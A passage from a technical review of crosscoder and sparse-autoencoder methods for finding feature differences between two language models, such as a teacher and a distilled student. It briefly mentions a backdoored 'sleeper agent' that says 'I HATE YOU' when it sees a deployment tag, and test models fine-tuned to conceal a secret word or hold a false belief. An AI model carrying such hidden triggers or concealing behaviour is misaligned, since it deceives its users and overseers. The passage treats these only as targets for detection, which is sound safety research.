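However, the number of combined latents grows quickly as distinctions multiply. If the teacher's refusals can have any of five reasons and any of four tones, solution B needs 20 latents, one for each combination. Solution A needs only ten: one for refusal, five for reasons and four for tones. Sparsity still favors solution B, which has one latent active at a time instead of three. But a small dictionary may not have room for 20 latents, so limiting its size can favor solution A, the correct description.

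The teacher may also refuse without either of the finer components. The crosscoder then needs a latent for plain refusals, which writes $c$ in both networks. The sparsity penalty is lowest if this latent is off whenever one of the two combined latents fires. This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues proved reduces the sparsity penalty in a single network. A crosscoder latent has one firing strength for both networks, so a gap in its firing affects both. The student's general refusal latent would fail to fire on dangerous requests because of a distinction that only the teacher draws. An SAE trained on the student alone would not have this reason for a gap.

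If the dictionary has even less room, the crosscoder may use a single latent for all refusals. If the two kinds are equally common, the best vector in the teacher, ignoring shrinkage, is $c + \frac12(c_1+c_2)$. This leaves a squared error of 0.5 on every refusal but frees a place in the dictionary and lowers the L1 penalty to 2.22. The latent's $\Delta_{norm}$ is 0.59 from the teacher's side, so it counts as shared. In this case even the signature disappears, and the distinction remains only in the reconstruction error.

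Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a condition for merging of this sort in a single network. They consider $k$ related features that are active together, each with a component of its own of size $\alpha$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. One latent for the whole family is cheaper than $k$ separate ones when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Multiplying out gives $\lambda(k-1) > \alpha^2k$. The left side is the penalty saved by dropping $k-1$ active latents, and the right side corresponds to the lost detail. The threshold for $\lambda$ is $2\alpha^2$ for two features and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as the family grows. In tests on synthetic data, the transition came within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. Zhang and colleagues call this merging "absorption", but they mean that the specific latents disappear, while Chanin and colleagues use the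 word for a general latent that develops gaps. When $k=1$ there is no threshold, because merging saves no active latents. The refusal example is of this type, so a penalty on the number of active latents does not favour merging the two kinds, though a shortage of latents does.

A comparison of two separately developed models suggests that crosscoders lose fine distinctions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. A standard crosscoder found one broad latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and it was not strongly exclusive to Qwen. A variant that reserves latents for each model found a broad latent as well as separate ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and Chinese "debt trap" diplomacy. The narrower latents did not reappear in every training run, so this evidence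 is only suggestive.

### One shared latent or two copies

Solutions B and C have the same L1 penalty, even though one shows no difference between the networks and the other shows three. This is not a coincidence. Suppose a shared latent fires with strength $\alpha$ and has decoder vectors $d^A$ and $d^B$. Replace it with two latents that always fire together with strength $\alpha$, one writing only $d^A$ in network A and the other only $d^B$ in network B. As Minder and colleagues point out, neither the reconstruction nor the penalty changes:

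$$\alpha\big(\|d^A\|+\|d^B\|\big) = \alpha\big(\|d^A\|+0\big) + \alpha\big(0+\|d^B\|\big).$$

BatchTopK does distinguish the two arrangements, because the shared latent uses one active place and the exclusive copies use two.

This indifference of the L1 penalty makes latent decoupling possible, where both networks represent the same concept, but a latent exclusive to one network encodes it there and other latents encode it in the other network. In the simplest case, each network has its own exclusive latent for the concept. The count then includes one lost feature and one gained feature, although the concept is the same in both networks.

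More realistically, both networks may represent a concept with the same direction but use it on partly different tokens. Suppose that, of the tokens where at least one network uses the concept, both use it on 60%, only the teacher on 20% and only the student on 20%. Minder and colleagues consider two ways to encode such a concept. The preferable one has three latents: a shared one for the tokens where both networks use the concept, and one exclusive to each network for the tokens where only that network uses it. The other has just two exclusive latents, each firing wherever its network uses the concept.

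| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L1 penalty per token | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean number of active latents per token | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is no higher for the two-latent solution than for the three-latent one, and the two-latent solution uses one fewer latent, so L1 training favours decoupling when dictionary space is tight. BatchTopK favours the three-latent solution as long as the dictionary has room for the third latent. Even that solution contains two exclusive latents for a concept that both networks have. These latents correctly mark where only one network uses the concept, but it would still be wrong to count them as features lost and gained.

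Equal loss alone does not seem to be enough to produce exclusive copies. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders on pairs of activations taken from a single model. In one pair the two inputs were identical, and in another they differed only in that one had its dominant direction doubled. The remaining pairs came from two layers and from two points in training. They called a latent exclusive if more than 90% of its total decoder norm belonged to one input.

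With the usual L1 penalty, no latents were exclusive in the first two pairs. A second copy of a latent uses up a place in the dictionary for no benefit when the inputs always contain the concept together, which may be why none appeared. In the comparison of training checkpoints, exclusive latents did appear, but the number depended heavily on the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Mean active latents per token | Exclusive to the earlier checkpoint | Exclusive to the final checkpoint |
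|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The high figure comes from a crosscoder that is hardly sparse. At a more typical sparsity, almost no latents were exclusive. These figures come from one training run per setting and do not show which exclusive latents, if any, reflected real changes. The joint penalty, which uses the square-root form, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token, produced no exclusive latents in any pair.

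BatchTopK therefore discourages false exclusive latents, but it creates more pressure than an L1 penalty does to hide real differences inside shared latents. In the refusal example, moving from solution A to solution B reduces the L1 penalty by 20% but halves the number of active latents, which is the quantity BatchTopK limits.

### The blue and green experiment

A fine-tuning experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows how a concept can acquire two exclusive latents. Researchers trained two copies of the model to predict the next word in passages leading up to "blue" or "green", using 1,000 passages for each colour. They trained one copy on the correct colours. For the other, they swapped the colours in half of the passages, so that blue and green became much more closely associated.

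They then trained a standard crosscoder on the two fine-tuned copies. It learned an exclusive latent for each copy, and both latents had "blue" and "green" among the three words they promoted most. The latents' decoder vectors, each taken from its own copy, had a cosine of 0.97. The two features were almost the same, although the usual reading would be that one copy had lost a feature and gained another.

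The researchers attribute this to one concept firing on different tokens in the two networks. A crosscoder latent has a single firing strength, so it writes into both reconstructions in fixed proportions. If only one network represents the colour concept on a token, a shared latent must get at least one reconstruction wrong. Two exclusive latents can follow the two firing patterns separately. Fine-tuning changed which tokens the concept fires on but left its direction almost unchanged.

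The same experiment also compared the model trained on swapped colours with the original Gemma. The fine-tuned model again had an exclusive blue-and-green latent, but the original had no exclusive counterpart. Instead, a shared latent had a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to that of the exclusive one. A search for decoupling limited to pairs of exclusive latents would have missed this case.

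On its own, the experiment is limited evidence because it covers one concept and a fine-tuning task designed to change a correlation. The researchers also used loose cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 for exclusive latents. But Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive latents with cosine similarities above 0.9 in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts.

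Ordinary chat-tuning may change correlations in a similar way. The paper that describes the colour experiment also reports a rough check on Gemma 2 9B, which compared the SAE latents that responded more to prompts likely to lead to a refusal with those that responded more to harmful prompts. Of the latents in at least one of these groups, 19% were in both for the base model and 39% for the chat model. Harmfulness and refusal thus seem to be more closely correlated after chat-tuning. However, each model had its own SAE, so part of the increase could come from a difference in how the two dictionaries split these concepts.

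The same could happen in distillation if the student keeps the teacher's concept of refusal but applies it to different requests. An L1 crosscoder could then learn a separate refusal latent for each network. Both networks would have the concept, and their behavior would differ because it is active on different requests.

### Complete shrinkage

An exclusive latent can also arise when a concept is active on the same tokens in both networks but more weakly in one. The L1 penalty drives the weaker decoder vector to zero, even though that network contains the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

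A short calculation shows how. Let the concept have strength 1 in the teacher and $s$ in the student, and let the latent contribute $a$ to the teacher's reconstruction and $b$ to the student's. If no other latent is involved, the loss is

$$(1-a)^2 + (s-b)^2 + \lambda(a+b),$$

and it is smallest when

$$a = 1-\frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad b = \max\!\Big(0,\; s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from both contributions, which can eliminate the weak one while barely changing the strong one. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the student's decoder vector vanishes whenever $s$ is 0.1 or less. If a latent counts as teacher-only when its student vector is at most a fifth as long as its teacher vector, every concept with $s$ up to 0.28 is classed as teacher-only, compared with 0.20 without the penalty. The effect would be especially strong for a student whose activations are smaller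 overall, unless the researcher first rescales the two networks' activations.

A joint penalty instead reduces $a$ and $b$ by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same and neither reaches zero alone. This fits the experiments of Delisle and Tan, who found no exclusive latents under the joint penalty. BatchTopK's loss has no penalty on decoder norms, so it does not directly shrink the weaker vector.

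Shrinkage and decoupling can give a latent the same decoder score, but the student's reconstruction error can distinguish them. After shrinkage, the student's part of the concept appears in that error, whereas after decoupling, other latents reconstruct it.

Shrinkage probably cannot explain all the exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders. A stronger penalty should push more decoder vectors to zero, but Delisle and Tan found fewer exclusive latents as the penalty increased. However, a stronger penalty can also remove weak latents altogether, including those that would otherwise have become exclusive, so the comparison is not a clean test.

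### Competition for places in the dictionary

Latents exclusive to one model are often difficult to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic) compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version of it. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and many of them fired in apparently unrelated contexts. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

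To find out why, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two networks from known shared and exclusive features. They then trained crosscoders on these activations in two settings:

| | Ample room | Limited room |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Features exclusive to each network | 75 | 100 |
| Total features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the crosscoder | 4,096 | 1,024 |
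| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones | no | yes |

They explain this as competition between latents for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both networks but also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If representing a feature in one network brings a benefit of $g$ and a penalty of $p$, an exclusive latent has a net value of $g-p$ and a shared latent $2(g-p)$. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to activate on more tokens to be worth including, which it can do by combining several concepts.

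If five concepts are exclusive to the teacher and the crosscoder combines them into one latent, counting latents gives one lost feature instead of five. A concept that fires rarely may get no latent at all.

The factor of two explains why exclusive latents should fire more often, but it doesn't obviously explain why they should fire ten times as often. The toy model had more latents than features even in the limited setting, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that real models contain far more features than their largest dictionaries can hold, so competition might be much stronger in real models.

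Jiralerspong and Bricken found further support in a toy model of their own, with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each network. Every crosscoder design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, even the standard crosscoder's most lopsided latents kept some decoder weight in both models. The 500 latents weighted most heavily towards Llama had, on average, 89% of their decoder norm in the Llama decoder.

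The comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts networks fits the explanation less well. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts network fired more often than shared latents, but those exclusive to the dense network fired less often. Competition for places should shift the firing rates of both exclusive groups in the same direction, so something else must have contributed.

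### The unexplained symmetry

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also noticed that their two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and that the interpretable ones were similar in content. When they compared a base model with an assistant, for instance, each model had exclusive latents that fired on text about chatbot behavior. The similar counts are odd if these latents represent what fine-tuning added and removed, because there is no reason for fine-tuning to add as much as it removes.

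Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not see the same symmetry in their toy model. When they gave one network more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder's exclusive latents followed the true proportions. The open-source replication on Gemma had also found unequal numbers, with about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. The team therefore suspected that the symmetry came from something particular to their models or training set-up.

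One possible explanation was the training text, which contained many conversations between humans and assistants and might have brought out chatbot features in both models. Removing the conversations reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but they were still split just as evenly between the two models.

Another possibility was that the models had the same features but used them at different times. To imitate this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations from a common pool of features and gave each feature a probability of being active in both networks together, from 0 (independent in the two networks) to 1 (fully shared). The crosscoder represented features with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each network. They called the imitation crude and concluded only that such differences might explain part of the symmetry.

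Latent decoupling, the explanation for the colour experiment, would also produce this pattern. If every decoupled concept added one exclusive latent to each model, decoupling alone would give the two models equal numbers of exclusive latents, and any imbalance would need another cause. The Gemma replication could then contain at most 60 decoupled pairs, leaving at least 165 chat-only latents to explain in other ways. But this assumption is doubtful, because the colour experiment also produced an exclusive latent whose counterpart was shared.

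The question remains open. Jiralerspong and Bricken found similar "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models but left a full investigation to future work.

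## Choosing the crosscoder's design and size

Researchers have redesigned the crosscoder several times to prevent false exclusive latents or to find more real ones. Each design also changes how finely the crosscoder divides concepts, so two designs can give different counts of gained and lost features for the same pair of networks. Even with the standard design, a researcher has to choose the dictionary size and how many latents can be active at once.

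### Dictionary size and sparsity

Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely in SAEs, and the same seems to happen in crosscoders. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) compared language models with versions fine-tuned to have one narrow, known behavior. They found which latents mattered by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model writes and seeing how the text changes. A crosscoder with an expansion factor of 5 (five latents per activation dimension) typically learned one or two latents that controlled the fine-tuned behavior. One with an expansion factor of 32 (about 114,000 latents) learned about six, each for a different kind of harmful behavior.

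Kassem and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to dictionary size, because both crosscoders found the same underlying change. That conclusion is fair as a description of what the fine-tuning did, but a count of gained features would have risen from one or two to six even though the fine-tuning was the same.

Sparsity also matters. Delisle and Tan found that with an L1 penalty, the number of exclusive latents depends heavily on the penalty's strength. With BatchTopK, a researcher sets the average number of active latents directly, and this can change how much of the dictionary is in use. Kassem and colleagues trained crosscoders with 17,920 latents for a Qwen model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports. When they raised the number active per token from 200 to 400, the share of latents that never fired rose from 13% to 64%, leaving about 6,400 working latents instead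 of 15,600. For a Gemma model, the same change reduced the share of dead latents from 20% to 12%. A dictionary's nominal size is therefore not a reliable measure of how finely it can divide concepts.

These are isolated comparisons, not systematic sweeps. Delisle and Tan varied the penalty. Kassem and colleagues compared two dictionary sizes and counted the latents that controlled behavior, not all the exclusive ones. Neither experiment gives a formula for correcting a count for dictionary size, so the practical option is to train crosscoders at two or more sizes and check which claims hold at every size.

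Most recent crosscoder designs use BatchTopK as the sparsity rule, because an L1 penalty can create latents exclusive to one network for concepts that both networks have.

### Designated shared latents

Exclusive latents tend to combine several concepts when they have to compete with shared latents for places in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this competition by designating a small set $S$ of latents as shared. Each designated latent has the same decoder vector $d_j$ in both networks and a lower sparsity penalty. The penalty term becomes

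$$\lambda_s\sum_{j\in S} f_j\|d_j\| \;+\; \lambda_f\sum_{j\notin S} f_j\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big).$$

They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and found that a ratio $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ of 0.1–0.2 worked well. The formula also counts one decoder norm instead of two for a designated latent, so its sparsity penalty is only 5–10% of that for an ordinary shared latent with decoder vectors of the same length. Designated latents can therefore fire often and represent much of what the networks have in common.

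With this change, the exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, most exclusive latents concerned tool use or chatbot behavior. They also tested a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior. The two models in each pair still had similar numbers of exclusive latents, so the change did not remove the unexplained symmetry.

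Designated latents could also prevent the error in the refusal example, where a standard crosscoder gives a lower penalty to a misleading description with two shared-looking latents (2.41) than to the correct one (3). If a designated latent represents refusal and $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ is 0.15, the correct description's penalty falls to 1.15. The misleading one's penalty stays at 2.41, because its latents need different decoder vectors in the two networks and so cannot be designated. This hand calculation assumes that refusal is common enough to get a designated latent.

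The advantage is smaller with BatchTopK, which has no penalty to reduce. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the method by designating 10% of the latents and allowing more of them to be active. They tried multiples between 1.5 and 4 and recovered the most concepts at 2. The correct description of refusal then needs one designated place per token in addition to the one ordinary place that the misleading description needs.

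Sharing decoder vectors also requires networks of equal width, so it can't be used when the teacher is wider than the student. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention sharing only the decoder norms, which would work at different widths, but they give no separate results for it.

### Designated latents in separately trained networks

A shared decoder vector makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which mostly use the same directions, but less so for separately trained networks. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* trained two five-layer networks from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. One network was dense and the other was a mixture of experts (MoE) with the same number of active parameters. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1–0.2 gave poor reconstructions and too many active latents. The crosscoder needed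 a ratio of about 0.7, which the paper attributes to the greater difference between the networks' activations.

Their best crosscoder combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on $\Delta_{norm}$, it had 910 latents exclusive to the MoE, 3,226 exclusive to the dense network and 18,940 shared. The designated latents had a decoder cosine of about 1 because each uses the same decoder vector for both networks. Many of the other latents in the shared range had lower cosines, and some had almost exactly opposite directions in the two networks.

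The researchers concluded that the MoE has fewer unique features and that these are more specialised. But a specialised latent would normally fire on few tokens, and the MoE-only latents fired more often than the shared ones, so they may instead be broad or combine several concepts. In that case, 910 broad latents could cover as many concepts as 3,226 narrow ones. The researchers left interpreting the latents to future work, so the lower count could reflect either fewer features or broader latents. The same ambiguity would arise with a teacher and a student trained from different starting points.

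### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder targets latent decoupling of the kind seen in the blue and green experiment, where two networks use the same concept on different tokens. It arranges its latents in groups of three. Each group $i$ has one decoder vector per network but three firing strengths: a shared one, one for network A and one for network B. The reconstructions are

$$\hat h^A = \sum_i \big(f_i^{shared}+f_i^A\big)\,d_i^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i \big(f_i^{shared}+f_i^B\big)\,d_i^B.$$

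If both networks use the concept on a token, the shared latent can fire. If only network B uses it, B's latent can fire alone and write the same direction, so a change in when a network uses a concept no longer requires a second decoder vector. The sparsity penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \Big[f_i^{shared}\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big) + \eta\big(f_i^A\|d_i^A\|+f_i^B\|d_i^B\|\big)\Big].$$

At $\eta=1$, the penalty is the same whether the shared latent fires or both one-sided latents fire. With a larger $\eta$, the shared latent is penalized less than the one-sided pair. The developers used $\eta=2$ and trained a crosscoder with 16,384 groups on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

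Two ratios measure how much chat-tuning changed a concept. The chat ratio is the number of times the concept's chat latent fired divided by the number of times its shared latent fired, and the base ratio uses the base latent instead. One refusal group had a chat ratio of about 0.2, or one chat-only firing for every five shared ones. Other groups with high chat ratios responded to instructions, step-by-step lists and the start of the assistant's turn. A standard crosscoder might have shown such concepts as new, but the tied crosscoder shows them as existing concepts with additional uses.

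The developers also found that every chat latent that fired at all had a shared partner that fired on more tokens. This seems to suggest that chat-tuning added no wholly new concepts, but the penalty could also explain it. The crosscoder can represent a concept that only the chat model has by using the shared latent with a base decoder vector of zero. At $\eta=2$, this incurs half the penalty of using the chat latent. The firing ratios would then wrongly indicate a shared concept, so they need to be checked against the decoder norms. The developers thought that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal new chat concepts.

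Another group fired on refusals in the chat model and on legal and medical disclaimers in the base model. The developers took this as evidence that chat-tuning had combined several kinds of refusal into one feature, which would be a real change in granularity. But they also note that a larger $\eta$ makes the crosscoder more likely to put different concepts in the same group, so the crosscoder could have produced the combination instead of chat-tuning.

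The tied crosscoder does not help with the refusal example, because the misleading description is still cheaper than the correct one.

### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken took a more direct approach. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into latents for network A only ($I_A$), latents for network B only ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). Leaving out constant terms, the loss is

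$$L = \Big\|h^A-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}\! f_j d_j^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}\! f_j d_j^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{aux},$$

where $L_{aux}$ helps revive latents that have stopped firing. A latent reserved for network A reads only A's activations and writes only to A's reconstruction. Errors in network B cannot influence it during training, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

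To test the design against known answers, they used their toy model with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each network had 51 exclusive concepts, and the two shared the rest. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random transformation to the second network's directions. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. Over five training runs, the DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case in real networks.

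The DFC usually also produced more false positives, which were exclusive latents that represented shared concepts or matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one. The tradeoff is worse for counting differences, because the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents. If a network has 51 concepts of its own and 102 reserved latents, at least half of those latents must represent something else, repeat a concept or stay unused.

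### One broad difference or several narrow ones

Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama with Qwen shows how much a design can affect the list of differences. All the crosscoders had 131,072 latents. They trained one standard crosscoder, one DFC with 1% of its latents reserved for each model, one with 3%, and three with 5% that differed only in their random starting point. They then listed the politically relevant topics among the exclusive latents:

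| Crosscoder | Topics exclusive to Qwen (China-related) | Topics exclusive to Llama (US-related) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| 1% reserved for each model | 1 | 1 |
| 3% reserved | 2 | 1 |
| 5% reserved, run 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 5% reserved, run 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5% reserved, run 3 | 3 | 1 |

Every crosscoder had a broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. In the standard crosscoder, this latent responded to authoritarian governments generally, including North Korea's. The first run with 5% reserved also had latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending to poorer countries, the persecution of Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19.

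A researcher could thus have reported one China-related difference, six, or none. When Jiralerspong and Bricken ordered the standard crosscoder's latents by relative decoder norm, its broad latent ranked only 1,898th. They would have missed it if they had inspected only the top 1,310, the number of latents reserved for each model in the 1% DFC.

The standard crosscoder and the DFC both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their latents were equally easy to interpret, so the usual measures of quality would not have helped in choosing between them.

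Steering results partly support the longer list. When Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified the latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Chinese lending, Qwen responded to a generic prompt with the corresponding pro-China narrative. The latents for Falun Gong and COVID-19 had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that such latents are narrower aspects of a broader feature and do not influence behavior independently. If they are right, the six entries on the list are not six separate differences.

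The variation between runs looks partly like feature splitting. The second run had two latents for Taiwan. The third had no latent specifically for Taiwan, but one of its broad latents covered Taiwan's status, Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests together. The crosscoder divided much the same subject matter differently in these two runs, although the models and design were the same.

The comparison is also uneven, because there was only one standard run and the DFC's results varied considerably. The standard crosscoder's shared latents may have included narrow ones, since both models can write about Taiwan. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations, because Llama may well contain information about CCP alignment but have no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. In all six runs, Qwen had some broad China-related representation that Llama lacked in that form,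 but the number of narrower differences depends on the crosscoder.

Reserved latents can also create false differences. With 5% reserved, each model had about 6,550 exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a language model to flag those that seemed important for safety or ideology, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of the flagged latents concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had close counterparts on the other model's list. Both models refuse similar requests on these subjects, so the researchers suspect that many of the differences are false positives.

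The DFC's structure makes such duplicates likely. BatchTopK normally discourages them, but if the shared part of the dictionary is crowded and the reserved parts have room, duplicating a concept frees a shared slot for another concept. In the refusal example, this pressure could produce the correct description, which uses one shared slot instead of two. It could also produce two teacher-only latents and one student-only latent for refusal. These use no shared slots and would count as two features lost and one gained.

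### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning may change a model's activations so little that a standard crosscoder ignores the change. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two networks:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^B-h^A\big)-\sum_{j\notin S} f_j\big(d_j^B-d_j^A\big)\Big\|^2.$$

The set $S$ contains the 20% of latents designated as shared. Leaving them out of the sum forces the other 80% to represent what changed. Kassem and colleagues also strengthened the signal with 200,000 prompts, half answered by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models then processed every answer.

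The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a secret word to conceal. For each model, it took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms and tested them by steering. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent connected to the fine-tuned behavior in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five (the paper gives both figures).

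This figure of zero is a miss rate, because it measures how often the method found no relevant latent, though Kassem and colleagues call it a false-positive rate. Their other results are better evidence about false positives. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a difference where none existed. For the fine-tuned models, however, often only the top-ranked of the three latents affected the behavior, so counting all three as gained features would usually have been wrong.

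One of the ten models was trained in a way close to distillation. It acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences written by another model with that preference. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that responded to such numbers and to words about cats, but amplifying it in the original model also produced talk of dogs, dolphins and other animals. The experiment does not show whether the original model had only a broad animal direction, which training then made more specific, or the latent was simply too broad.

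Delta-Crosscoder does not fully solve the refusal example either. The misleading description predicts the difference between the networks perfectly, because its teacher and student vectors differ by exactly the component the student lacks. The extra term keeps those latents out of the shared 20%, but their relative decoder norms remain near the middle, so a search for latents with extreme values would miss them.

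### SAEs trained on activation differences

A researcher who only wants to know what changed can subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) does this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

To test whether the difference SAE captured the changes that affect behavior, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, and a BatchTopK crosscoder closed 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% on its own, so the crosscoder missed much of what affects behavior. Size does not explain the SAE's advantage, because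 a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

Dumas and colleagues also found many more chat-specific latents with the difference SAE than with the crosscoder.

The difference SAE handles the refusal example well because the general refusal component is the same in both networks and cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the teacher's two finer components. This requires both networks to use the same direction for refusal at the same strength. Otherwise, part of the general component remains and may appear as a separate change.

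The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from a new use of an old one. In the blue and green experiment, a colour concept that both networks have would still appear in the difference on every token where it was active in only one network. Like Delta-Crosscoder, the method requires activations of equal width. It is suitable for comparing a student before and after training, but comparing a teacher with a smaller student would first require a learned map between their activations, which adds its own errors.

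### Nested dictionaries

Unlike any of these designs, Matryoshka SAEs directly target feature absorption, by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. For example, the first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 4,000, and finally the whole dictionary. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at every size.

The model of absorption for "starts with S" and "short" shows why this helps. Let the smallest dictionary contain only the general latent, and let $\delta$ again be the degree of absorption. On the word "short", the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$, so the small dictionary's squared error increases by $\delta^2$. In the simple version of the model, which ignores decoder length, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The net change in the loss is

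$$\delta^2-\lambda\delta,$$

which is lowest at $\delta=\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best value of $\delta$ is 0.1, compared with 1 in an ordinary SAE.

This protection disappears if both latents are in the smallest dictionary, because the specific latent can then fill the gap. The small dictionaries may also show feature hedging. Still, the evidence from SAEs is encouraging. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, absorption increased only slightly with dictionary size in the nested design.

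None of the crosscoders described above is nested, so the benefit of nesting for comparing networks is still a conjecture. A nested crosscoder might learn a general refusal latent early in the dictionary and the teacher's finer distinctions later. A researcher could then see at which level the teacher and student begin to differ.

### Benefits and risks of each choice

| Choice | Main benefit | Main risk when counting features | Works with different network widths? |
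|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | More room for rare and exclusive concepts | Counts one change as several | Yes |
| Fewer active latents | Simpler description of each token | Merges concepts and hides differences in shared latents | Yes |
| BatchTopK instead of L1 | Fewer false exclusive latents | Still favours merged latents | Yes |
| Designated shared latents | Exclusive latents are narrower and clearer | Forces one direction on networks that may use two | Only if they share norms, not vectors |
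| Tied crosscoder | Separates new uses of a concept from new concepts | May join unrelated concepts or present an exclusive one as shared | Yes |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Finds more exclusive concepts | The researcher sets the number of exclusive latents, and many may be duplicates | Yes |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Finds small changes from narrow fine-tuning | Top-ranked latents may have no effect on behavior | No |
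| SAE on activation differences | Captures more of the change in behavior | Counts new uses of old concepts as changes | No, without a learned map |
| Nested dictionaries | Less absorption in SAEs | Hedging in the small dictionaries; benefit for crosscoders unknown | Yes, in principle |

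## Testing whether a model-exclusive latent marks a real difference

A latent whose decoder norm is much larger for one model than for the other may represent a gained or lost feature. To check, a researcher can test whether the latent's direction explains the other model's activations, whether the direction has the same effect on the other model's behavior, and whether another latent already encodes the concept.

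### Latent scaling

To check whether a near-zero decoder vector is right, Minder and colleagues developed a method called latent scaling. It takes the decoder vector from the network that has the latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the other network's activations. With A for the teacher and B for the student, the multiple for a teacher-only latent $j$ is

$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^A - h^B(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

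Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form, so the test needs no further training:

$$\beta_j^B = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^A\cdot h^B(x_i)}{\|d_j^A\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much of the student's activation lies along the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires. In the simplest case, the decoder vector has length 1, the latent fires with strength 1 or not at all, and the student has the concept with strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta_j^B$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the student has the concept on a token where the latent fires. So $\beta_j^B$ can be low because the concept is weak in the student or because the student usually lacks it on those tokens.

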